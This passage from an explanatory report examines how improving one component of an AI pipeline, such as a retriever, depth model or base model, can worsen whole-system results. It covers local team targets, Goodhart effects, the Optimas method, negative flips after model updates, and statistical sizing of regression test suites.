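The result is a three-dimensional cloud of points, which two further models use together with the photographs to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers tried two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on KITTI, a public collection of street scenes.

They changed only the disparity model's training objective, from minimising errors in distance to minimising errors in disparity. These objectives differ because distance is a constant divided by disparity. With a constant of 400 (an invented value), a disparity of 40 means a distance of 10 metres, and an error of one unit can change the estimated distance by about 26 centimetres. A disparity of 8 means 50 metres, and the same error can change the estimate by 7 metres. A model that minimises errors in distance therefore has to estimate disparity especially accurately for distant objects.

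The new version of the disparity model did better on its own test, with an average disparity error of 1.21 instead of 1.28. The table gives the detectors' average precision for three-dimensional boxes, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better.

| Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
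| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four scores fell. The fourth hardly changed, but that detector's score on a second measure, which uses a view of the scene from above, dropped from 50.49 to 48.29.

For cars, the likely cause is upstream error. The new disparity model reduced error from 1.32 to about 1.2 within 20 metres but increased it from about 1.1 to about 1.2 beyond that, and most cars in the scenes are fairly far away.

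That explanation does not work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres. Wu and colleagues suspected the training data, which included people at every distance. The distant ones had become noisier, which could make it harder for the detector to learn what a person looks like. To check, they retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only. The new disparity model then scored higher than the old one with both designs, at 34.20 against 30.53 for Point-RCNN and 46.14 against 44.10 for Frustum PointNet. Point-RCNN only returned to about its score before either change (34.42), whereas Frustum PointNet ended up about three points higher than before.

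The published scores have no margins of error, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the one-point falls for cars. Chance is a less likely explanation for the pedestrian result, because the score fell by almost seven points and the repair worked as predicted. The experiment covers only one system on one set of street scenes, and its detectors are small models that their owners can retrain at will. A retailer that rents a language model usually adapts by rewriting a prompt or changing what the model receives instead.

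### More passages and fewer correct refunds

The retriever in the refund assistant can cause a similar loss. Suppose the search team has the retriever return fifteen passages instead of five. The passage that answers the question is now included more often, but the model has to find it in more text.

| | Five passages | Fifteen passages |
|---|---|---|
| The needed passage is present | 80% | 90% |
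| The model answers correctly when it is present | 90% | 78% |
| The assistant answers correctly overall | 72.0% | 70.2% |

The last row is the product of the two above it, if every request without the needed passage counts as a failure. Out of 1,000 requests, the new retriever supplies the passage for 100 more. If the model's 78% accuracy applies equally to these and to the 800 requests that already had their passage, the retailer gains 78 correct answers in the first group but loses 96 in the second, where correct answers fall from 720 to 624. The net result is 18 fewer correct answers.

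The search team would report a ten-point improvement. The model team's tests would show no change, because they supply the correct passage directly. With the passage present in 90% of cases, the model would have to answer 80% of those cases correctly to keep the system's overall accuracy at 72% (0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72).

Counting every request without the passage as a failure slightly favours the new retriever, because a model sometimes answers correctly without it, from general knowledge or by luck. If the model got one in ten of these requests right, the totals would be 74.0% and 71.2%, and the loss would grow from 1.8 points to 2.8. Some failures may also be more serious than others. An assistant that finds no rule can pass the customer to a clerk, but one given fifteen rules may apply the wrong one and pay the customer.

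*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) measured how extra passages affect small models that always receive the passage containing the answer. With that passage alone, Phi-2 gave exactly the expected answer to 52.5% of questions. Adding 19 passages that resembled the question but did not contain the answer lowered the figure to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of the 19 with passages of little relevance raised it to 30.5%, although the number of passages stayed the same and the length was similar. Resemblance therefore does some harm of its own, but the replacement recovered only 6 of the 28 points lost. A refund policy contains many passages that resemble one another, such as the rules for opened and unopened electronics. However, Phi-2 is far weaker than the models companies now use, so these results don't show how much accuracy those models would lose.

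### Results from current retrieval systems

A retriever with a better score can also make a stronger model perform worse. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) gave models 500 real software faults to repair. For each fault, the model received a description and twelve excerpts from the program's files, and had one attempt, without tools. The researchers then ran the program's tests to see whether the repair worked.

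One study compared two settings of the same retriever. The first allowed only one excerpt per file, so the twelve excerpts came from about twelve files, which included the file that needed repair in 87.8% of cases. The second allowed several excerpts per file and typically covered about five files, which lowered that figure to 80.6%. A team that judged the retriever by how often it found the right file would choose the first setting, and the system under study used it by default for that reason. But GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 39.2% of the faults with the first setting and 46.8% with the second.

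Both settings used the same number of excerpts, so too much text was not the cause. A model needs the lines it has to change, and one excerpt per file often missed them. The second setting roughly doubled the share of those lines that the model received, from 9.0% to 17.9%. The problem looks like what *Fixes That Fail* calls upstream error from mismatched measures, because finding the right file isn't the same as finding the right lines. Adkins and Trapaidze are cautious here because their setting changed both the number of files and the depth of coverage, and they did not separate the two.

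The harm also depended on the rest of the system.

| Model and conditions | One excerpt per file | Several excerpts per file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, original retriever | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, original retriever | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, keyword search | 37.2% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, able to open any file | 65.9% | 64.5% |

With a keyword-matching retriever, the setting that found the right file more often also led to more repairs. When Claude Sonnet 5 could open files itself, the researchers detected no difference, but this comparison changed both the model and the conditions. A test across four programming languages found a 2.6-point gap in the same direction as the main result, but the gap was not statistically significant. Better retrieval is more likely to make the refund assistant worse if the assistant has to answer from a fixed set of passages than if it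 can search again.

Better retrieval can also make no difference. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a phone without an internet connection. A new search model raised the share of relevant passages from 27.0% to 39.6% on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya. The answers contained 12.5% of the key medical facts before the change and 12.6% after it, compared with 17.8% without retrieval. Ren explains that the small language model often avoided specific advice, whatever passages it received. A revised prompt largely fixed this and raised all three answer scores, but the version without retrieval still scored highest.

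Ren also tried to improve the ranking of passages. On a retrieval benchmark built from the assistant's own medical guidelines, the share of relevant passages rose from 48.5% to between 72% and 79%. The ranking did not improve on the Kenyan cases, which were the ones that mattered, because the benchmark had used different questions. On those cases the share was 24% to 28%, about the same as before, and the answers did not improve.

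A prompt from the same project that asked for a structured consultation with more concrete advice was an improvement for one model but a risk for another. With Qwen3.5-397B, a very large model, the share of key facts rose from 29.5% to 55.3%, and the number of dangerous answers fell from 1 to 0. With the much smaller Gemma 3n, the share also rose, from 29.7% to 38.9%, but dangerous answers increased from 4 to 15. A language model graded the answers. A second one checked those graded as dangerous and confirmed all 4 from before the change but only about 7 of the 15 from after it. The increase may therefore be smaller than it first appears, and no clinician has reviewed these answers.

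None of these experiments retrained the model that reads the passages, so they don't strictly meet Wu and colleagues' definition. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) comes closer, because it compares methods that train the retriever and that model together. On two sets of questions, one existing method produced a better retriever but worse answers than a simpler method did. The paper's new method improved both. Its inventors had an interest in showing the older method's weakness. Even so, the results suggest that joint training can prevent the problem, but only with a suitable method.

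For agents, there is more evidence that good components can still make a poor system than that improving a component makes the system worse. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, reports that agents that get most individual tool calls right often fail the whole task. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) found that a small model did worse with five added components than with tools alone, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well in both setups.

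### How often improvements backfire

Most of these studies looked for cases in which improving a component does not help the system, so they provide little evidence about ordinary updates. Wu and colleagues write that improving one model often improves the models downstream. Their table supports this, since every detector did far better with the true disparities than with either version of the disparity model. Better depth information helped the system, and the harm came from one particular way of improving it.

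Adkins and Trapaidze discuss a June 2026 study by He, Sun and colleagues in which better retrieval did help. On the same 500 software faults, recovering more of the relevant context for each task raised the share of successful repairs from 70.4% to 78.6%. That system could give the model tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) or more, so one useful file did not have to displace another. A retriever that finds more material may therefore help a product with plenty of room for context and hurt one that allows only twelve excerpts.

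A proper estimate of how often a component's score and the result of the whole task disagree would need a representative collection of component updates, with both measured for each update. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, show that the literature on agents is far from providing one. They examined 94 comparisons and diagnostic results from 42 studies in which researchers had replaced one decision-making part of an agent, such as the part that selects tools or decides when to stop. Only 33 compared how well the agents completed whole tasks, and only 14 of those reported how uncertain the difference was. Many of the others measured something narrower, such as whether the agent chose the right tool. Zhang and Chang did not draw a random sample, and they decline to estimate how often the two results disagree.

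## Setting team targets that follow the system's results

In Adkins and Trapaidze's experiment, a team judged on how often its retriever found the right file would have chosen the setting that led to fewer repairs. A local target is the score a company uses to judge one team's component. The system goal is the result the whole product should achieve and the limits it must stay within. Teams need local targets because they can measure them quickly and mostly control them, but a target affects which work a team neglects.

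### How targets redirect effort

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem with a mathematical model of an employer and a worker who has several tasks. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to teach the tested basics at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

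In a simple version of the model, the worker spends t₁ hours on a task the employer can measure and t₂ hours on one it can't. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each hour's worth of measured work. The effort costs the worker C, which depends only on the total hours. The worker therefore chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

α × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An hour of either task takes the worker the same effort, but only the measured task earns a bonus, so any bonus leads the worker to spend all their time on it. With no bonus, the worker still does some work, because people in the model enjoy working up to a point. The worker is also willing to divide the hours as the employer asks. If the result is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

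This result is extreme because any hour spent on one task is taken from the other. In a more general version, work on one task can make the other easier, in which case a bonus for the measured task encourages work on both.

Several of the assumptions fit the retailer's teams. The search team has limited hours, so time spent improving passage ranking can't be spent removing outdated policies from the index. Its engineers probably also do some useful work that no target rewards. If the company judges them only on passage recall, the share of relevant passages that the retriever finds, they have less reason to continue that work.

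Other assumptions of the model fit less well. Few companies pay engineers per point of recall, and a target that affects promotions or reputation may influence them less than a bonus would. The model also assumes that more of the measured work always benefits the employer, so the only danger is neglect of other tasks. In an AI system, improving a component's measured performance can itself harm the system's results.

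Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against strong rewards for individual projects when people also contribute to a team effort that is hard to measure. Component teams are in much the same position. In the economists' model, it is better to make one person responsible for each task and to put easily measured tasks in a different job from the rest. The retailer could therefore assign the upkeep of the index to someone it doesn't judge on recall. But the economists acknowledge that some tasks can't be separated, since a worker can usually produce more by taking less care. Their evidence comes from businesses such as electronics sales and fast food, so it doesn't show how strongly software teams respond to a score.

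### Choosing a target from past releases

A company can choose a local target in five steps:

1. State the system goal and decide how to measure it.
2. Propose several metrics for the component.
3. Compare past changes in each metric with changes in the system result.
4. Set limits on what must not get worse while the team improves the metric.
5. Repeat the comparison once the team has begun to optimise the metric.

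Suppose the retailer measures the system result as the share of refund requests that the assistant handles correctly. The search team proposes two metrics, passage recall and the share of questions that someone could answer from the top three passages. The table shows how all three measures changed over five past releases, in percentage points. The figures are invented.

| Release | System result | Passage recall | Answerable from top three |
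|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +4 | +1 |
| 2 | −1.0 | +6 | −2 |
| 3 | +1.0 | +2 | +1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +5 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −1 | +1 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (exactly together). To calculate it, take each number's distance from its own average, multiply the paired distances and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of the two sums of squared distances multiplied together:

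- Passage recall: −6.6 ÷ √(2.7 × 30.8) = −0.72
- Answerable from top three: 3.9 ÷ √(2.7 × 6.8) = 0.91

Recall rose most in release 2, when the system result fell by one point. The top-three share followed the system result much more closely, so it looks like the better target.

Five releases are weak evidence, however. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.99 for the top-three share, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect. For recall, the interval runs from −0.98 to 0.44, which includes a moderate positive correlation. Trying many metrics also makes a high correlation more likely to appear by chance. If the search team tested ten metrics that were unrelated to each other and to the system result, at least one would have about a 15% chance of reaching 0.91.

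The other teams also changed their parts in these releases, so the system result may have moved for reasons unrelated to search. The search team can get better data by putting old versions of its retriever into today's assistant, leaving everything else unchanged, and running each version on the same requests. It can also test versions it never released, which gives it more than five comparisons.

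### What driving tests show about cheap metrics

Research on self-driving cars has compared quick metrics with a system's results. In a quick test, a driving system plans the next four seconds, and software scores the plan against recorded traffic. In a slower test, the system drives whole routes in a simulator where other cars react to it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight systems that had been tested both ways.

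The quick test's overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulated driving score. Rank correlation compares only the order of the systems. The test's measure of progress along the road had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, but its measure of avoiding collisions had a correlation of only 0.45. An older metric, the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove, had no statistically significant relationship with the driving score in a group of seven systems.

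SafeDrive had the best results of the eight systems on all three safety measures but came fifth in simulated driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, because the simulator penalises cars that drive too slowly or run out of time. Their data show only correlations, though, and the systems also differed in their sensors and training.

Avoiding collisions still matters. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so there was little variation from which to measure a correlation. A measure like this may be needed as a limit even if it makes a poor target. The retailer could likewise require that payments to impostors never increase, even if they are too rare to affect the overall result much.

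A correlation can also depend on which systems the researchers compare. *iPad* (2025), which introduces a driving model of that name, compared 20 versions of the model saved during training. Versions with better collision scores in the quick test tended to drive worse in the simulator. The paper suggests this may be because the recorded traffic in the quick test doesn't react to the car. The search team should therefore test versions of its own retriever instead of relying on a correlation across other companies' products.

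### Why a good metric can stop working

Past releases show how a metric behaved when nobody was trying to raise it. Once the metric becomes a target, the team looks for changes that raise it, including kinds the team had never tried before. This problem is often called Goodhart's law.

For example, the search team could increase the top-three share by making each passage four times as long. The top three passages would then contain the answers to more questions, but the model would have much more text to read and might apply the wrong rule. The 0.91 correlation could not reflect this risk if passages had the same length in all five past releases. The retailer could prevent this problem by limiting the total length of the three passages. It could also limit search time and the number of passages that contain outdated rules.

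Two measures can also be correlated because they share a cause. Perhaps the customer-service department rewrote confusing policies before releases 1, 3 and 5, which made passages easier to find and easier for the model to understand. Raising the top-three share by another method would then improve the system's results less.

The fifth step matters because no set of limits will cover every possibility. Suppose the top-three share rises by 3 points in each of the next three releases while the system result stays the same. The retailer should then replace the search team's target, even though the team has met it. Wang and colleagues recommend similar periodic checks for driving metrics and warn that developers may learn to "game" an imperfect substitute.

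### Scoring a component by its effect on the next one

A company can include the next component in the score instead of relying on past correlations. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) does this for the part of a self-driving car that detects nearby objects. Ordinary accuracy scores penalize missing a distant parked car about as much as missing a car braking just ahead.

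The researchers trained a planner, a model that predicts where the car will go next, and ran it twice on each scene. It received the real objects in one run and the detector's output in the other. Their score, called PKL, measures how much the two predictions differ:

PKL = sum over future moments of D(prediction from real objects, prediction from detected objects)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A perfect detector scores zero. A detector that misses fast or nearby vehicles scores worse than one that misses the same number of slow or distant ones, even though nobody wrote a rule requiring this.

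Philion and colleagues also showed people pairs of detection errors that PKL and a standard score ranked differently, and asked which error was more dangerous. Of 730 answers, 79% matched PKL's ranking. Some comments suggested that participants had not fully understood the task, and the study did not test whether choosing detectors by PKL makes cars drive more safely.

Li and Yang (2023) point out in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* that a change of plan is not always harmful. A car may make a long detour around a traffic cone that isn't there and lose only time, while a slight swerve in response to another error may make it hit a real cone. Li and Yang therefore measure each error by how it affects the planner's rating of its options.

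In one example, a car receives a penalty of 10 for continuing straight ahead if a cone is in the way and no penalty if it isn't, while braking hard always carries a penalty of 5. The cone is off to one side, so the car should continue. If the detector places the cone in the car's path, braking appears to have the lower penalty and the car stops unnecessarily. An error that moved the cone from one position outside the car's path to another would not affect the choice.

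The search team could do something similar by running the model on each request twice, once with the correct passages and once with the retriever's passages. A difference in wording between the two replies would not affect the score, while a wrongly refused refund would affect it a lot. But the score would apply only to the model used to calculate it, so the search team would have to recalculate it when the model team released a new base model.

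### Learning a target for each component

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, try to keep such targets up to date automatically. (This is a different group from Wu and colleagues of *Fixes That Fail*.) Their method, Optimas, trains a local reward for each adjustable component, which is a model that gives the component's output a score. The aim is that an output with a higher local reward should also lead to a better result for the whole system. If a and b are two possible outputs for the same input x, the condition is:

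if r(x, a) ≥ r(x, b), then average R after a ≥ average R after b

Here r is the local reward and R is the global reward, the score of the system's final answer. The average is over repeated runs of the later components, because they may respond differently each time.

Applied to the refund assistant, the method would work as follows:

1. The retriever produces two sets of passages for the same message about a broken kettle.
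2. The rest of the assistant runs several times with each set. Suppose it pays the correct refund in four of five runs with set A and in two of five with set B (invented figures).
3. Optimas trains the retriever's local reward to score A above B, and repeats this with many other pairs.
4. It picks a component at random and adjusts it to increase its local reward. Depending on the component, this can mean rewriting a prompt, training a model or changing a setting such as the number of passages.
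5. It keeps the change only if the global reward improves on a small set of validation examples. It then collects new pairs and updates the local rewards.

The updates are needed because a change to one component affects the others' targets. For example, if the model team's new model handles long texts better, a set of passages that used to cause errors may become the better choice. Later components also start to receive inputs that their local rewards have never scored.

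Wu, Sarthi and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems of three to five components each, and compared it with the unadjusted systems and five other methods. TextGrad and DSPy rewrite prompts, LLMSelector chooses a language model for each component, REINFORCE trains components directly on the system score, and hierarchical behaviour cloning trains them to imitate outputs from successful runs. The table shows the best of these methods for each system. The scores run from 0 to 100, but the measure differs between systems.

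| System | Unadjusted | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 (REINFORCE) | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 (LLMSelector) | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| Questions that need several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| Code generation | 36.7 | 35.7 (TextGrad) | 38.9 |

Optimas came first on all five systems. The paper reports an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best alternative, but its own scores give about 10.6%, because on two systems it compared Optimas with a weaker alternative. Some of the gains are small in absolute terms. The product test had only 99 users, so the lead over REINFORCE amounts to two or three correct recommendations. The researchers also stopped DSPy from adding worked examples to prompts. They considered this fairer, but it may have lowered DSPy's scores.

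Optimas needed the equivalent of about 710 runs of the whole system on average, similar to the prompt-rewriting methods DSPy (790) and TextGrad (800). For product recommendation, about 120 runs went into training the local rewards, 100 into updating them and 93 into checking changes. The researchers estimate that training that system's models also took about six hours on a graphics processor.

The learned rewards do not fully satisfy the condition. When two outputs led to different system results, the local rewards scored the better one higher in 78% of cases on average, from 65% for medical questions to 91% for code. A general language model asked to judge the same outputs did no better than chance. In the system that answers questions from several documents, the local reward was highest with five passages, while the system did best with ten, although its results with five and ten differed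 little. The final check on the whole system is therefore essential, but it used only 20 examples, so a lucky result on one or two could make a useless change pass.

Optimas also depends on the global reward measuring what the developers want. In the same question-answering system, the global score penalised extra words, so the answer component's local reward came to favour short answers, and the new prompt limited their length. Short answers suited the benchmark, but a customer whose refund has been refused may need an explanation. If the retailer took its expected answers from an outdated policy, Optimas would train every component to follow that policy. Its training would also not account for fraud unless the global reward did.

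### Giving every team the system score

Since local targets need so much care, an alternative is to judge every team by the system result. No team could then do well by making the assistant worse, and nobody would have to find a substitute metric. The search team would also have a reason to remove outdated documents, since the errors they cause would count against the team.

The system score is noisy. Suppose the assistant handles about 85% of requests correctly and the retailer tests each version on 1,000 new requests. Chance alone can then shift the difference between two versions' scores by about three points in either direction. The retailer would need about 40,000 requests per version to detect a real change of half a point. Testing both versions on the same requests lowers that number but doesn't eliminate the noise. Wang and colleagues note that the same model's score in the driving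 simulator can vary by about 5 points from run to run, as much as the gap between some of the systems they compared.

The system's result can also take a long time to obtain. Philion and colleagues explain that testing cars on real roads takes a very large number of miles as the cars improve, because failures become rare and no two journeys are the same. A search engineer who tries ten settings in an afternoon can't wait for thousands of simulated customer conversations after each one.

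Even from an exact system score, a team could learn little about its own work. If the search team's change adds a point and the model team's change takes one away, both teams see no change in the score. The search team may abandon a good idea, and the model team has no reason to look for a fault. Each team also does all the work on its own changes but shares the credit with three others.

The REINFORCE comparison gives some idea of how much is lost by relying on the system score alone. On product recommendation, the only system where Wu, Sarthi and colleagues could use REINFORCE, it needed more than three times as much data as Optimas and produced a smaller gain. This is one experiment on training small models, and engineers can reason about their work in ways that a training algorithm can't. But they face the same difficulty in working out which part of a change in the final score they caused.

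For the retailer, a combination makes more sense. The search team can use the top-three share to choose between settings during the week, then test the most promising retriever in the whole assistant with the other parts unchanged. The company should count the new version as an improvement only if it meets the agreed limits and the system result holds up. It should be cautious about tying promotions to the top-three share, because the engineers are the most likely to notice when that number no longer reflects what happens to customers, and they need to be able to report it without hurting their chances of promotion.

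## Testing a change to a component that several teams use

Next quarter the model team at the invented retailer will replace the base model in both the refund assistant and the coding assistant. The search team can test a new retriever in the one assistant that uses it, but the model team has to find out whether its change suits two products with different prompts, tools and users.

Suppose the two product teams supply 1,000 test cases between them, and the model team runs the old and new models on all of them. (All figures in this example are invented.) The new model passes 50 cases that the old one failed and fails 30 that the old one passed, so passes rise from 900 to 920. The results for each assistant look very different:

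| | Cases | Old model passes | New model passes | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | 150 | 140 (93.3%) | 112 (74.7%) | 1 | 29 |
| Coding assistant | 850 | 760 (89.4%) | 808 (95.1%) | 49 | 1 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 900 (90.0%) | 920 (92.0%) | 50 | 30 |

The refund assistant used to fail one case in 15 and now fails one in four. The drop doesn't show in the pooled score because the coding team happened to supply 85% of the cases. If the two assistants had been weighted equally, the average would have fallen from 91.4% to 84.9%.

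### Negative flips

A negative flip is a test case that the old version passed and the new version fails. The negative flip rate measures how much of the old version's success the new version loses:

negative flip rate = cases broken ÷ cases the old version passed

The rate is 3.3% for the two assistants combined (30 ÷ 900), but 20.7% for the refund assistant (29 ÷ 140) and 0.1% for the coding assistant (1 ÷ 760).

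In an early Microsoft Research study of the problem, *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) first trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data, varying only the random elements of training. Both models in a pair were right about 70.5% of the time, but the second got wrong an average of 5.5% of the cases that the first had got right. Retraining can therefore cause new errors even if nobody has changed the data or the design.

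The researchers also measured how many of the new model's errors the old model had made too. In the refund example, the new model fails 38 cases. The old model had failed only 9 of those, so about three quarters of the errors are new, and a product team's existing workarounds may not catch them.

In another experiment, the researchers retrained a model that reads characters, which a company might use to check receipts against a list of fake brand names such as "G00gle" with two zeros. They used five times as much data but deliberately swapped some labels between similar characters, such as "o" and "0". Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. From the accuracy on each character, they calculated that the chance of misreading the fake name "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86.4%, though they did not run a real fraud check. They also note that a newly failing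 test case does little harm if customers rarely send anything like it.

Later work also found negative flips in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models on six benchmarks. In the five main updates, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. Yet on one programming benchmark, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the tasks its predecessor had solved, out of only 43 to 125. In another test, one old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

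Sheng and Lu tried to predict these flips from signals such as the new model's confidence, but no signal worked well for every task and update. On one set of multiple-choice questions, low confidence predicted flips well when the researchers already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly, but only slightly better than chance when they didn't. A company therefore can't rely on such signals to find broken requests in live use, and needs test cases with known answers. The study covered models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that answered without extended reasoning, so flips may be more or less common in the larger models that companies rent.

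Developers can also try to prevent flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method by Xie and colleagues that improves a model while keeping its negative flip rate at zero or below a fixed limit. In classifiers, flips are most likely when developers add new categories, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). The safeguards team should therefore expect them when it trains the filter to recognise a new type of fraud.

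### The procedure

The team that supplies a shared component, here called the producer, can test an update in six steps:

1. Register every consumer team.
2. Ask each one for a small test suite and a tolerated loss.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same cases.
4. Report each consumer's results separately.
5. Try the new version on copied live traffic.
6. Release it gradually and keep a way back.

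**The register** should record which version each team uses and which features it depends on. Access logs help to find teams that never registered. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies of ordinary software, reports that users of a component often rely on behaviour its makers never intended to promise. For example, the retailer's harness might search the filter's explanations for the word "fraud". If the safeguards team changes this to "suspicious claim", the harness will stop detecting the warning.

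**The tolerated loss** is the largest fall in its own results that a consumer team will accept. The refund team might accept a loss of two points overall but no additional payments to impostors. The team should set these limits before it sees any results, because a team eager for the new model's other benefits will be tempted to call any loss acceptable.

**Running both versions on the same cases** also means using the same harness, prompt and tools, set up as the consumer has them. Even then, some answers will change by chance. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that rounding errors can make one model give different answers on different hardware, or when it processes the same request alongside different ones, even with the model's random choices switched off. The producer can measure this effect by running the old version twice. If four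 refund cases break between two runs of the same model, four broken cases under the new model are no cause for concern by themselves.

Each team that uses the component should get a separate report with the pass rate, the number of cases the change fixed and the number it broke. The report should also include the broken cases, because a product team can often see a pattern in 29 failed refund cases that the model team would miss.

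**Copied live traffic** shows how the new version handles requests that nobody thought to put in a suite. In this method, called shadow deployment, both versions receive each request, but only the old version's reply reaches the customer. The product team has to replace the refund tool with a stand-in that records the new version's attempted refunds without paying anyone. Live requests don't come with correct answers, so a clerk has to read a sample of those on which the two versions disagree.

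This method works less well for long conversations. Suppose the old model approved the refund, but the new one asks for a photograph of the kettle. The customer's next message replies to the old model, so it doesn't show how the new model would have handled the photograph.

**A gradual release** might send 1% of conversations to the new model, then 10%, then the rest. The old model stays available so the retailer can switch back within minutes. Switching back prevents further mistakes, but it doesn't recover money already paid to the wrong people. The retailer therefore needs a record of which version handled each conversation.

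### How many cases a suite needs

A team with a small test suite can miss a serious loss. Suppose a consumer team wants to detect a fall in its pass rate from 90% to 87%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if there is one, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the versions are equally good.

If each version runs its own independent sample of cases, the number of cases per version is approximately:

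n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term is the random variation in the two pass rates, and 0.03 is the drop in pass rate to detect.

If both versions run the same cases, only the cases on which they differ add variation. Suppose the new version breaks 5% of cases and fixes 2%, which gives the same three-point fall. Then:

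n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.02) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 610

Testing both versions on the same cases cuts the number of cases needed by almost two thirds, because an unusually hard sample no longer puts one version at a disadvantage. The size of the reduction depends on how often the versions agree. If the new version broke 12% of cases and fixed 9%, the fall would still be three points, but using the same cases would not reduce the number needed.

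Kübler and colleagues at Amazon use this approach to check whether a compressed or accelerated model has become worse. Their method builds on a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test ignores every case on which the versions agree. If the versions are equally good, each changed case is as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. In the refund example, 29 of the 30 changed cases are breaks. The chance of getting at least 29 heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin is about three in 100 million.

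In one of their experiments, compressing part of a small Llama model's working memory lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points across several benchmarks. An analysis that treated the scores before and after compression as independent could not distinguish this loss from chance. The test on individual cases gave strong evidence that the loss was real, since chance alone would produce one this large with a probability of only about 0.00002. Their test checks only for losses, which reduces the number of cases needed in the example above from 610 to about 480.

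The refund team's 150 cases were enough to detect a fall of almost 19 points. But if an update changes the results of 7% of cases, a suite of that size has 80% power only for falls of about six points or more. A team that can accept a loss of at most three points therefore can't safely approve an update just because the test shows no significant difference.

Confidence intervals make this clearer. Suppose a new version breaks four of 150 cases and fixes two, so the measured loss is 1.3 points. The approximate 95% interval runs from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 4.5, which includes losses the team would not accept. With 600 cases, 16 breaks and eight fixes, the measured loss is the same but the interval ends at a loss of 2.9 points, just within the limit. (These figures are invented.)

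Kübler and colleagues recommend removing test cases whose results are unlikely to change, because they cost money to run and add almost no information about whether a model has become worse. They cut one large benchmark by nearly half while keeping most of the cases whose results changed. This approach suits comparing a model with its compressed version. The refund team should still keep its impostor cases, even if every version so far has passed them, because a single failure could be expensive.

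A gradual release is a poor substitute for a large enough test suite. If the assistant has 2,000 conversations a day, sending 1% of them to the new model gives it only 20 a day. Detecting a three-point fall would take about 900 conversations with the new model, or more than six weeks, even with unlimited results from the old model. The first stage of a release can limit the damage from a large failure, but it will usually miss a small one.

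### False alarms from many suites

A producer with many consumers faces the opposite problem as well. If 20 teams run independent suites, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Most harmless updates would therefore trigger an investigation, and teams would probably start to ignore the warnings. The table compares two remedies, assuming 610 cases per suite and the same pattern of changes as before.

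| Method | Chance of any false alarm in 20 suites | Chance of detecting a real three-point fall in one suite |
|---|---|---|
| Test each suite at the 5% level | 64% | 80% |
| Test each suite at the 0.25% level | 5% | 41% |
| Test at the 5% level, then repeat any alarm on new cases | 5% | 64% |

The stricter level is 5% divided by the number of suites. At that level the tests miss more real losses, and restoring 80% power would take about 1,160 cases per suite. The second remedy, a repeat run, adds only one run per harmless update on average. The repeat has to use new cases because the old ones would probably reproduce the same sampling error. Each team therefore needs to keep a second set in reserve and replace it after use.

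A single test on all the cases together would also avoid multiple alarms, but it can only show whether the new model is worse on average. In the refund example, it would have shown an improvement.

A producer might use the stricter level for ordinary quality and treat every payment to an impostor as an alarm. A false alarm takes a few hours of someone's time, but missing a real impostor could do much more harm.

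### Selecting tests at Alibaba

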